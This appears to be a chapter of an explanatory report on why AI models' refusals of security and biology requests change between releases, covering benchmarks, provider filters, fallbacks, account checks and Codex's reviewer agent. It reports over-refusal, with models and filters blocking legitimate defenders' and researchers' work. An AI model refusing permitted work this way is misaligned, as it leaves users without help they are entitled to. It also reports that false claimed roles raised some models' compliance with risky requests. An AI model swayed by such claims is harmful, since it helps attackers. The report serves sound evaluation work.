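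Settings can also change how often a model refuses. One such setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for plainly harmful views about 90% of the time when asked at low effort, and about 25% at high effort. A researcher who tested two releases at different efforts could easily mistake an effect of that size for a new policy. Effort made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.5, so no standard correction would work for every model.

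The researcher should also test both releases in the same harness, because its hidden instructions can cause refusals, and from the same account, because vetted users face looser limits. An account that sends hundreds of requests for exploits may attract extra checks partway through the test. If the researcher finishes testing one release before starting the other, only the second will face those checks. Alternating between the two releases avoids this.

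The same judge should label both sets of responses. For a follow-up test, the *RefusalBench* team had to replace two of its three AI judges. One replacement judged 58.1% of the responses it read to be non-responsive, but the ones it mislabelled were full technical answers.

### Why a refusal rate is not enough

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. If two models each receive 50 safe requests and 50 risky ones, one could refuse all the risky requests and the other all the safe ones, and both would have a refusal rate of 50%.

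| | Safe requests refused | Risky requests refused | Refusal rate | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50% | 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Model B | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |

Model A mostly refuses the risky requests, while Model B might as well toss a coin. The discrimination score captures the difference:

discrimination score = correct compliance rate + correct refusal rate − 1

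The correct compliance rate is the share of safe requests that the model helps with, and the correct refusal rate is the share of risky requests that it refuses. Adding the two rates and subtracting 1 gives a score that Saebo and colleagues call refusal quality and statisticians call Youden's J. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or helps with everything scores 0. The score is negative if a model refuses safe requests more often than risky ones.

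Real models differ as much as the invented ones. In *RefusalBench*, Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of the prompts but scored only 0.038, because it refused harmless prompts almost as often as dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% and had the best score of the 19 models, 0.787.

The score treats a missed attack and a blocked defender as equally bad, so a developer who considers one missed attack worse than ten blocked defenders would reasonably reject it as a guide to policy. The score also requires someone to sort the requests into safe and risky, which is difficult in security work.

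### What CyberDualEval measured

Saebo and colleagues took their 430 tasks from four existing collections, which range from hacking-contest puzzles to real flaws in web software. Each task has three phases: an analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit. The model receives the source code in every phase and a description of the flaw in the last two. Every phase starts in a new session, so a refusal in one cannot influence the next.

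The researchers count all 430 analyses as safe and all 430 exploits as risky. The 157 proofs of concept at grades 1 and 2 on the experts' four-point danger scale count as safe, and the 273 at grades 3 and 4 count as risky. That makes 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if the provider stopped or rerouted the request, or if the model wrote a fixed marker it had been told to use only when declining on safety grounds. This method leaves little room for grading errors, but it counts vague or watered-down answers as compliance. To see whether the help was any good, the researchers checked the results in 401 of the 1,290 phases. For example, they accepted a proof of concept only if it worked on the flawed program and failed on a repaired copy.

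They tested ten models: two from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and three Chinese open-weight models. Six of the closed models form pairs of an earlier and a later release in the same line. (Sol and Terra are separate models within each OpenAI generation.)

| Earlier and later release | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused, of 157 | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused, of 273 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6.1 Terra | 6, then 157 | 35, then 273 |
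| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | 157, then 157 | 273, then 273 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 | 146, then 157 | 207, then 273 |

### What changed between the releases

Terra changed the most. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk proofs of concept, and GPT-6.1 Terra refused all of them. Sol users would have noticed no difference on these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol already refused every proof of concept. Whether OpenAI seemed to have become stricter would therefore depend on which model a person used.

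The change in Terra also removed a real danger. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41.4% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check, and GPT-6.1 Terra completed none. These results support both the users who say they have lost legitimate help and the developers who say the older model was too easy to misuse.

Opus 4.8 already refused 93.0% of requests for lower-risk proofs of concept, so Opus 5.5 had little room to refuse more. Oddly, Opus 4.8 refused the higher-risk ones less often, at 75.8%. The filter may have reacted to the type of flaw rather than to how dangerous the answer would be, since low grades often go to memory errors that only crash a program, while high grades often go to flaws in web software.

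Between the two Opus releases, help with plain analysis fell more than help with proofs of concept. Opus 5.5 helped with 37.6% of all safe requests but refused every proof of concept, so it helped with about 221 of the 430 analyses, or 51%. Opus 4.8's published scores imply that it helped with at least 85% of them. The drop in analysis matters more to someone who only wants to know what is wrong with a piece of code.

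Opus 5.5 refused some kinds of analysis far more often than others. Its reported success rates imply that it accepted nearly all of the 190 analyses that the researchers could check, in which the request named particular files and asked for a finding in a set format. It accepted only about one in seven of the other 240, in which the request let the model look for a flaw more freely. Those 240 also more often included a running server to test against, so the open-ended wording may not fully explain the difference.

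Newer OpenAI models also stopped sooner. GPT-5.6 Terra used an average of about 367,000 tokens before refusing, compared with about 1,500 for GPT-6.1 Terra. For Sol, the average fell from about 26,500 to 262. Stopping early wastes less of the user's time and money but leaves less finished work.

### How well the models discriminated

No model scored higher than the very crude rule of helping with every analysis and refusing everything else. A model following this rule would help with 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuse all 703 risky ones, for a score of 0.733. GPT-6 Astra came closest, at 0.724, because it did almost exactly that and refused only five analyses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.555 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.554. Opus 5.5 refused every risky request, so its score equals its correct compliance rate, 0.376.

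By this measure, Opus 5.5 was worse than Opus 4.8 at telling safe requests from risky ones. It improved on risky requests, where Opus 4.8 had completed 21.6% of the tasks that the researchers could check, but worsened by more on safe requests.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 scored equally but behaved differently. Opus 4.8 helped with more of the safe requests and more of the risky ones, so defenders and attackers would both probably prefer it.

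The scores also depend heavily on which requests the researchers classified as risky. If every proof of concept counted as risky, GPT-6 Astra would have helped with 425 of 430 safe requests and refused all the risky ones, for a nearly perfect score of 0.988. OpenAI's examples for GPT-5.5 show the model declining to write a proof-of-concept exploit for a user without vetted access, so Astra may be doing roughly what the company intends. A benchmark can't settle whether Astra's 157 refusals of lower-risk proofs of concept are over-refusals, because that is a dispute about policy.

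The open-weight models rarely refused requests. GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five and MiMo V2.6 Pro ten, so their discrimination scores are close to zero. They also completed the largest shares of the tasks that the researchers could check, both safe (62% to 68%) and risky (59% to 64%).

A release can refuse more requests and still be good at the work it accepts. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8. The upgrade therefore helps users whose requests Opus 5.5 accepts, but not those who need proofs of concept.

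### Stated roles and provider filters

Saebo and colleagues also tested whether it matters who the user claims to be. They added a short introduction to 50 of the tasks, in which the user claimed to be a student, a security team member or a penetration tester, or explained that the request came from a benchmark. The introductions hardly changed how GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek responded.

Without an introduction, Opus 5.5 helped with 53.4% of the safe requests in this smaller set. With one, it helped with between 37.0% and 50.7%, and the student introduction produced the lowest figure. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of the risky requests without an introduction and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one. A defender who gives an honest introduction could therefore get less help from Opus 5.5, while an attacker who gives a false one could get more from GPT-5.6 Terra. A comparison of releases should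 use the same wording for any such introduction.

Provider filters or fallbacks produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. For Opus 5.5, all but five were fallbacks, so a user with fallback switched on would usually have got a response from an older model.

Provider filters also caused many of the refusals in other tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that, on the hard, safe prompts from OR-Bench, the provider blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused about three-quarters of the refusals, a smaller share than in CyberDualEval. Wintermute (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on biology tasks and found that provider filters were the most common source of refusals in those tests too. Many of the combinations refused routine research at least as often as tasks with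 a hidden hazard.

Models differ in how often the provider's filter, rather than the model itself, stops a request, even within one company. On the 50 high-risk questions in Yang and colleagues' security test, a provider block was the typical outcome for GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-5.6 Luna tended to give limited help. A comparison of two releases therefore measures each model together with its filter. It can show that users get less help from the new release, but the model itself may be no less likely to help than before.

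### What could distort the comparison

With only one run per phase, small differences could be due to chance. Saebo and colleagues also left reasoning effort at each provider's default, which was medium for the OpenAI models and Opus 5.5 but high for Opus 4.8. Some of the difference between the two Opus releases may therefore come from this setting. The direction of the effect is unclear, because a model that reasons for longer may judge a request better but also produces more text for a filter to flag. The defaults do, however, reflect what users get if they don't change any settings.

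Both models in each pair ran in the same harness, but the harness differed between companies. The Opus models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, and the open-weight models in a third program. Comparing GPT-6.1 Terra with Opus 5.5 therefore partly compares Codex with Claude Code.

Starting each phase in a new session probably mattered less. When the researchers let GPT-5.6 Terra keep the same session across phases on the 50-task set, it refused 41 times instead of 44.

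Neither pair shows exactly when the change happened. Opus 5 came between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 came between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1, so the tightening may have started with one of those intermediate releases.

### A check from biology

In May 2026, *RefusalBench* tested three consecutive Opus releases using the same 141 prompts, instructions, temperature and judges, and sent each prompt five times. The prompts concern protein design and come in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group ask for the same kind of work, but one involves a harmless human protein, another a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the third a protein from the most tightly controlled microbes and toxins.

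| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline prompts refused | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use prompts refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Discrimination score | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than the two earlier releases, entirely because it refused benign prompts. The earlier releases already refused every dual-use prompt, so a stricter filter could not refuse any more of them. The stricter filter did catch a few more borderline prompts, which some people would count as an improvement, but these are not included in the score.

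Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. A prompt counted as refused if most of its five trials ended in refusal. Twenty-one of the 23 prompts were benign. The result supports the users who complained in April that Claude was blocking work in computational structural biology. It is only indirect evidence about refusals of security requests, for which Anthropic uses a separate classifier.

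The next release, Opus 4.8, was less strict. It refused 57% of the benign prompts and scored 0.43 on the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, about halfway back to the level of Opus 4.6. The team had replaced two of its three judges by then, so the comparison is less reliable. But the drop in refusals is probably real, because most of Claude's refusals in these tests were provider blocks, which the team counts without using the judges.

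*RefusalBench* also shows why scores from different tests are hard to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.132 when the dual-use prompts count as risky, because it refused only 17.0% of them, but 0.922 when the risky prompts are a separate set of 15 openly harmful requests. It refuses obvious threats but seldom refuses a research request because of the organism involved. The paper mainly uses the first method, and the leaderboard uses the second. Both methods give the same result for the Opus releases, since those models refused every prompt in both risky sets.

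### Releases that became less strict, and companies that moved apart

Refusals have also fallen across successive releases. Cui and colleagues tested three snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the hard, safe prompts in their benchmark, OR-Bench. The March 2023 snapshot refused 57.4% of them, the June 2023 snapshot 38.4%, and the January 2024 snapshot 12.7%. Chen and colleagues had found a small drop between the first two snapshots that could have been due to chance, but the OR-Bench results suggest it was real.

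The January 2024 snapshot was also more willing to answer toxic prompts. It refused only 62% of those in a companion set, which gives it a discrimination score of about 0.49. Across the 32 models in the study, those that refused more toxic prompts usually also refused more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings).

In those years, the share of safe prompts refused by Anthropic's models fell from 99.8% for Claude 2.1 to 43.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the share refused by Google's rose from 9.7% for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would have seen, because Cui and colleagues kept only prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

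In a later study, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four models, and later their successors, with 726 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 refused substantially less often than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of attempts that produced harmful answers rose from 19% to 27% for the GPT models and from 9% to 19% for the Claude models. Alibaba's newer Qwen model refused slightly more often than its predecessor and produced fewer harmful answers. A panel of 17 people rated the first set of answers and a panel of 12 rated the second, so differences between the panels could explain part of the change.

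Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, asked one AI agent to change the mind of another, which played an ordinary person, and measured how often the first agent tried. Many models that refused to help with a crime directly were willing to try to talk someone else into it. When FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models in February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now almost never attempted persuasion on plainly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro did so nearly every time, up from 35% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

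The result for Gemini depends on the reasoning setting. At high effort, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 25%, compared with 35% for the older model, so Google's new release was not clearly worse at every setting. Kowal and colleagues also tested several versions of Gemini Pro from the preceding year and found that their rates rose and fell with no overall trend.

These three tests are evidence against the idea that each release is stricter than the last, though none of them focused on security work. Within about a year, Anthropic's models became less strict on one set of prompts and stricter on another.

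### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher sends the same 100 legitimate security requests to an old release and a new one. The old release refuses 12, close to the 12.2% refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues found among real requests from defenders. The new release refuses 20. Even an increase this large may be due to chance.

The simplest check treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. If the releases were equally strict, a gap of eight or more in either direction would occur about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). Researchers usually require a figure below 5% before they call a difference real.

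A better check uses the fact that both releases received the same prompts. Suppose the results look like this:

| | New release refuses | New release helps |
|---|---|---|
| Old release refuses | 9 | 3 |
| Old release helps | 11 | 77 |

The releases agree on 86 prompts, so only the other 14 can show which one is stricter. On those, the new release added 11 refusals and dropped three. The exact McNemar test treats each change as a coin toss, equally likely to go either way if the releases are equally strict. Of the 16,384 possible sequences of 14 tosses, 470 (2.9%) have 11 or more heads. Doubling this to allow for an equally large gap in the other direction gives 5.7%, or p = 0.06.

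The paired result is more suggestive but still misses the usual threshold. With separate samples, the researcher would need about 330 prompts per release to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 20%. With paired prompts, about 170 would be enough if responses changed in the same proportions as in the table. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that across 40 comparisons of language models, the paired test typically needed fewer than half as many items.

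When each prompt is sent five times, the five answers are likely to agree, so they carry less information than answers to five different prompts. For Opus 4.7 in *RefusalBench*, the count of 23 prompts to none is therefore a safer figure than the count of individual trials, 112 to one, although the trial count looks more impressive. Even the prompt count would occur by chance only about once in four million comparisons.

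The main differences in CyberDualEval also pass this test, despite the single run. GPT-6.1 Terra added 151 refusals of lower-risk proofs of concept and dropped none. Opus 5.5 added only 11 and dropped none, but chance alone would produce a split that one-sided only about once in 1,000 comparisons. The test rules out only chance, however. The two Opus models ran at different effort settings, which could also have produced this result.

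## Why refusals change after an update

An update can change the model, the filter around it, how particular accounts are treated, or the instructions the model receives from the program people use. Any of these changes can turn an answer into a refusal. A model can also lose the ability to do a task, and users may mistake that for a refusal.

### Retraining

Developers write a policy on what a model should refuse, collect example requests, and train the model to refuse some and answer others. Users then send it millions of requests that were not among the examples. The same parameters produce every answer, so an adjustment that makes the model refuse one request also affects its responses to similar ones.

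This can change a model's responses to many borderline requests at once. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model estimates the danger of each request on a scale from 0 to 1 and refuses at 0.5 or above. Of 1,000 kinds of security request, 80 have an estimate between 0.45 and 0.5. If new training raises every estimate by 0.05, the model will start to refuse all 80. It will still explain compiler warnings and refuse to write ransomware. Someone whose work falls among the 80 will find the model much stricter, while most other users will notice no change.

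Campbell and colleagues found that a prompt's overall meaning predicted refusals better than its attack-related words did. This fits the picture of a model refusing based on an estimate of danger, although real models don't contain a single such estimate.

OpenAI deliberately changed how its models refuse requests with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models, such as o3, either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two questions that ask for the same information about igniting fireworks from a distance. o3 gave a full technical answer to the one that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the blunter one.

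OpenAI's new method, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. It starts with a set of model answers. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy and chooses one of three responses:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- general guidance without operational detail, if the topic is restricted but not forbidden;
- a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative, if no part of the request is safe to answer.

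Another model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy text from the remaining examples and train the new model on them, so it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a request and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Two other models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is the product:

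reward = h × s

The invented scores below show how this might work for a request to write an exploit.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| An explanation of the flaw with some attack details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| An explanation of the flaw and how to fix it | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A refusal without a reason | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training on these scores would favour the explanation with a fix. But the safety scores depend on OpenAI's written policy. If a revised policy treated the attack details as fully safe, the reward for the answer that gives them would rise from 0.40 to 0.80, the highest in the table. Training a new release on the revised policy would change its answers to many similar requests.

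OpenAI revised its policy on illicit activity when it adopted the new method. Under the old policy, models refused requests that seemed to be for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the response depends on whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so a model may describe in broad terms how thieves steal cars. It must still refuse a user who states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

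Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of the training method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with each method. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, although it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity. It was also more helpful, especially on malicious prompts, where it gave warnings and safer alternatives instead of flat refusals. Of the released models, GPT-5 had a share of safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points higher than o3's.

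The automatic helpfulness score covers only answers that the grader considered safe. If o3 gave a fireworks hobbyist full instructions and GPT-5 withheld the numbers, the score would not reflect the hobbyist's loss. A separate test partly addresses this gap, because human reviewers compared whole answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. But the reviewers had not asked the questions themselves, and the results group security with other illicit activity.

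The new method could make answers more or less helpful, depending on the request. A security worker might get useful general guidance on a question that o3 had refused because of its tone, but no longer get operational detail on a neutrally worded question that o3 had answered in full. A count of refusals would reflect the improvement but could miss the lost detail.

Training for another purpose can also affect refusals. In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 adapted for long programming jobs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that the new model followed the company's security policy slightly less well than GPT-5.2 Thinking on requests outside the training data. It was also easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model. Yet it became slightly less helpful on high-risk dual-use requests, with almost no drop on benign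 ones. OpenAI trained the model for both programming and security policy, so it is unclear from these results which kind of training caused the changes.

A developer's own tests can miss such shifts. OpenAI used edge cases and adversarial examples to train GPT-5-Codex, released in 2025, on malware requests. The model scored 1, the maximum, on a set of expert-written malware tests, and its predecessor, codex-1, scored 0.98. Scores this close to the maximum reveal little about how the two models' responses differ on other security requests.

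Retraining probably explains few of the refusals on leading closed models in late 2026, since provider filters or fallbacks produced 99.5% of these models' refusals in the CyberDualEval tests. Retraining matters more for open-weight models that people run without a filter, and for partial answers, which the model writes itself.

### The classifier

A safety classifier typically gives each request or answer a score, and the service blocks any that score above a threshold the company sets. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. In the invented figures below, a service receives a million security requests a day, and one in 1,000 comes from an attacker.

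| Threshold | Attackers' requests blocked, of 1,000 | Legitimate requests blocked, of 999,000 | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 (80%) | 4,995 (0.5%) | 86% |
| Medium | 950 (95%) | 19,980 (2%) | 95% |
| Low | 990 (99%) | 99,900 (10%) | 99% |

Most blocks are false alarms even at the high threshold, because legitimate requests outnumber attackers' requests by 999 to 1. If b is the share of requests that come from attackers, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it blocks, then:

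share of blocks that are false alarms = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + cb]

If attackers sent one request in 100, instead of one in 1,000 as in the table, 68% of the blocks at the medium threshold would still be false alarms. At the table's rate, a filter that caught 95% of attacks would have to block no more than about one legitimate request in 1,050 for half of its blocks to be correct. So a high share of false alarms is not evidence that the company built its filter carelessly.

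Each further gain in safety also blocks more legitimate requests for each attack stopped. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one stops 150 more of the attackers' requests and blocks about 15,000 more legitimate ones, or 100 for each one stopped. Moving from medium to low stops only 40 more and blocks about 80,000 more legitimate ones, or 2,000 for each one stopped. A company might still accept this if a single attack could do enormous damage. Anthropic made this kind of choice when it launched Fable 5 with an unusually large safety margin.

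People who use agents notice a change in the threshold more, because one session can involve dozens of requests. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of requests at random, a session of 50 requests has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. At 2%, the chance is 64%. In practice, false alarms cluster around certain files and topics, so some projects would be interrupted constantly and others not at all.

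A company can change its filter without changing the model. Anthropic apparently did this in early April 2026 and certainly did in July, when it added a classifier to Fable 5.

Refusals can also change because a new model comes with a new filter. OpenAI applies additional automated safeguards when customers use its API to access models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* lists GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. If a new model has a higher rating than the previous one, the safeguards can therefore block more requests even if the model itself refuses no more often. OpenAI says that these safeguards differ from those in Codex and that it is still calibrating them. The same model can therefore give different results in the API and in Codex, and the results can change again without a new release.

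Vaughan's blog post about Codex, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, counts at least ten substantive bug reports about false alarms between April and July 2026. The flagged work included routine system administration and maintenance of a local project. One user reported that false alarms had even blocked the verification for trusted access. Vaughan concludes that the classifier reacts to combinations of words such as "token" and "payload", but this is a guess, because users can see that a session stopped but not which part of it triggered the filter.

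### Fallback and account history

When a flagged message makes Anthropic's apps fall back to an older model, that model stays selected, so one flag can make many later answers worse.

When a request to GPT-5.6 in Codex is flagged, OpenAI runs an additional check that delays the answer. The answer then either continues or is replaced by a notice that the content can't be shown. During the wait, Codex may offer to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that does not use these additional checks. OpenAI says this control never switches models without telling the user. A user who accepts may still get a weaker answer and later remember only that GPT-5.6 did the job badly.

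The account-wide checks that follow a high number of flagged requests apply to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. They have no fixed duration and stop once recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria and a temporary period has passed. New flagged requests can extend that period. OpenAI says a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation. Users can report a mistake, but doing so does not immediately remove the checks.

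Automated systems decide which requests look risky, so false alarms presumably count towards the limit too. OpenAI describes the limit only as a high volume of such requests, but suppose it is 20 flags a week. If an analyst sends 600 legitimate requests a week and the filter wrongly flags 2% of them, the analyst gets 12 flags. In a busy week with 1,200 requests, the analyst gets 24 flags and goes over the limit, although the work is no riskier. The same would happen in an ordinary week if OpenAI retuned the filter and it flagged 4% of the requests. A modest change to the filter could therefore slow down everything a heavy user does without a light user noticing any difference.

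When OpenAI suspends a company's access to a model because of suspicious traffic, the company's requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy". If the company attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, so someone who has never sent a security request can get an error because of a colleague's work. The suspension lasts seven days, though customers can appeal to end it sooner.

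OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers whose agreements bar it from retaining their data, and the error can appear halfway through an answer.

When OpenAI introduced rerouting for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. With request-level checks, an account's earlier requests would not affect how a harmless question was handled. But the rules for GPT-5.6 that summer still included account-wide checks, so earlier requests still mattered.

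Users can easily mistake these checks for an update because the checks start after a burst of security work, affect unrelated requests, and end without an announcement. OpenAI may seem to have tightened the model one week and loosened it the next.

### Instructions in the product

The harness's instructions can cause refusals even if the model and the provider's filter stay the same, as happened with Claude Code in April. In July 2026, Codex had a similar problem with auto-review (also called Guardian), a feature in which a second AI agent reviews certain actions before the main agent takes them and decides whether to allow them. The reviewer follows written instructions and receives the conversation and tool results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning.

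OpenAI released Codex 0.144.0 on 9 July (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.144.0*, 2026). According to Vaughan, this version gave the reviewer new instructions that led to many false alarms. The reviewer treated uploading code to the user's own private repository as data theft, and publishing a software package as an attack on the people who would install it. Four days later, OpenAI released version 0.144.2, which restored the previous review policy "after rolling back a prompting regression", according to the release note Vaughan quotes. The note confirms the fault and the reversal, but the examples of blocked actions come from Vaughan's post.

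Users may mistake an action blocked by the reviewer for a refusal by the model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex passes the reviewer's reason to the main agent and tells it not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a safer alternative or stop and ask the user. If it stops, the user sees a message much like a refusal, in which the model explains in its own words why it can't continue.

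Codex also interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews of the same turn. If a reviewer wrongly denies one action in ten at random, the chance that it denies three particular actions in a row is one in 1,000, but the chance rises to one in eight if it wrongly denies half of them. Bad instructions can therefore prevent the agent from finishing jobs that a few isolated denials would only have slowed down.

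The faulty instructions came with a particular version of Codex, so two colleagues could get different results from the same model if only one had updated. OpenAI says a company or an individual user can also change the reviewer's policy, so the differences may not come from an OpenAI update.

In August, Codex changed how it treats models that specialise in security. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the program now overrides the user's approval settings for these models. It lets them change files only in the project's workspace and requires approval for requests to go further. Auto-review handles these approvals if available, and otherwise the user does. A vetted user who switches to a more permissive security model may therefore get fewer refusals from the model but more interruptions from Codex.

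One update can also combine several changes. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.166.0, released on 29 October, which explained safety blocks more clearly and suggested safer follow-up prompts. The same version added GPT-6.1 Terra to the models available in Codex, and that model refused every proof of concept in the CyberDualEval tests. A user who installed the update and switched from GPT-5.6 Terra to the new model would have seen new messages and many more refusals on the same day. The new messages came from Codex, but the extra refusals probably came from the filter on the new model.

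OpenAI released seven more versions of Codex in the following three weeks. The full list of changes for the last version, 0.170.0, includes three technical changes to the Guardian reviewer that the summary at the top does not mention. There is no sign that these made the reviewer stricter, but a user who reads only the summaries could miss a change that did.

### Capability mistaken for willingness

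A model that can't do a task may give a vague answer or broken code, which users may mistake for reluctance. A developer can also weaken a model's hacking skills on purpose. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share it missed.

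This fall could reflect more refusals or more failed attempts, because the test counts only completed tasks. Someone has to read the model's answers to find out which occurred. Users who upgraded probably would not have noticed a loss, because the previous model had scored only 33%.

Removing training material makes particular sense for an open-weight model like this one, because the resulting gap in its knowledge remains wherever people run it. However, someone with enough data and computing power could fill the gap by training the model further.

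Willingness can also change without any loss of skill. OpenAI found no meaningful decline in GPT-5.2-Codex's capabilities, despite the small drop in its helpfulness on high-risk dual-use requests. Users of Opus 4.7 had to consider both explanations, because Anthropic had experimented with reducing the model's hacking skills and also added a stricter filter. A poor analysis could have come from weaker skills, but an error about violative cyber content came from the filter.

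A more capable model may trigger more blocks even if the filter hasn't changed. A filter that checks answers as well as requests is more likely to stop a working exploit than a failed attempt. An old release might have answered a request with useless code, while a new one writes code that works and gets blocked. To the user, this would look like a new restriction.

### Signs of each cause

Several causes can act at once, and the signs below are typical rather than certain.

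| Cause | What the user would see | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Refusals or partial answers in the model's own words, on many similar borderline requests, after a new release or snapshot | The developer, or anyone who can run both versions of an open-weight model |
| A change to the classifier | Error messages or fallbacks under the same model name, for many users at once | The provider |
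| A new filter on a new model | Blocks on the new release, while the old one still accepts the same request | The provider, whose documentation may list the models with extra checks |
| Account history | Delays, checks or errors that can affect unrelated requests and later stop, while other accounts have no trouble | The provider, from the account's records |
| Product instructions | An agent that stops in one program or version but continues with the same model in another | The program's maker, or anyone who compares versions of an open-source program |
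| Reduced capability | An attempt at the task that is vague, wrong or does not work | The developer, or researchers who check the results |

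## How users can detect a change from outside

On the afternoon of 12 February 2026, a programmer noticed that Codex had become much slower and felt very different from that morning. They expected answers from GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. After turning on Codex's detailed logs, they found an answer labelled "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", a snapshot of an older model, and posted the log entry in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News.

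At the time, OpenAI's classifiers were rerouting suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, and most versions of Codex did not show a notice when this happened. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic. It acknowledged that the classifiers might occasionally flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to security, and asked users to report mistakes with a feedback command.

In another Hacker News thread, posted by usefulposter, the commenter connorshinn wrote that a bug had made OpenAI flag some users wrongly and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. This explanation is second-hand, because the OpenAI passage that connorshinn quoted describes the checks but doesn't mention a bug. The programmer also reported that the switch to GPT-5.2 later happened again, even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to prevent it.

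The log entry is good evidence that GPT-5.2 wrote that answer, but it doesn't show why the switch happened or whether OpenAI had flagged one request or the whole account. The logs also don't show when the switch began, because the programmer turned them on only after noticing a difference. The entry marks the response as completed and lists no error, so software that watched only for errors would have missed the switch.

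The slowness would have been weak evidence without the log, because GPT-5.3-Codex could itself be slow. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that the model was about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex and wondered whether heavy demand on launch day was the cause.

A model's name in a usage record can also mislead, because an agent can use a second model for side jobs, such as reviewing the main agent's actions. In *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, a user whose results got worse after an update concluded that Codex was secretly downgrading people to smaller models, but a list of models used doesn't show which one wrote the bad code. The February log is stronger evidence because it attaches the model's name to a particular response.

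### Tracking a model's probabilities

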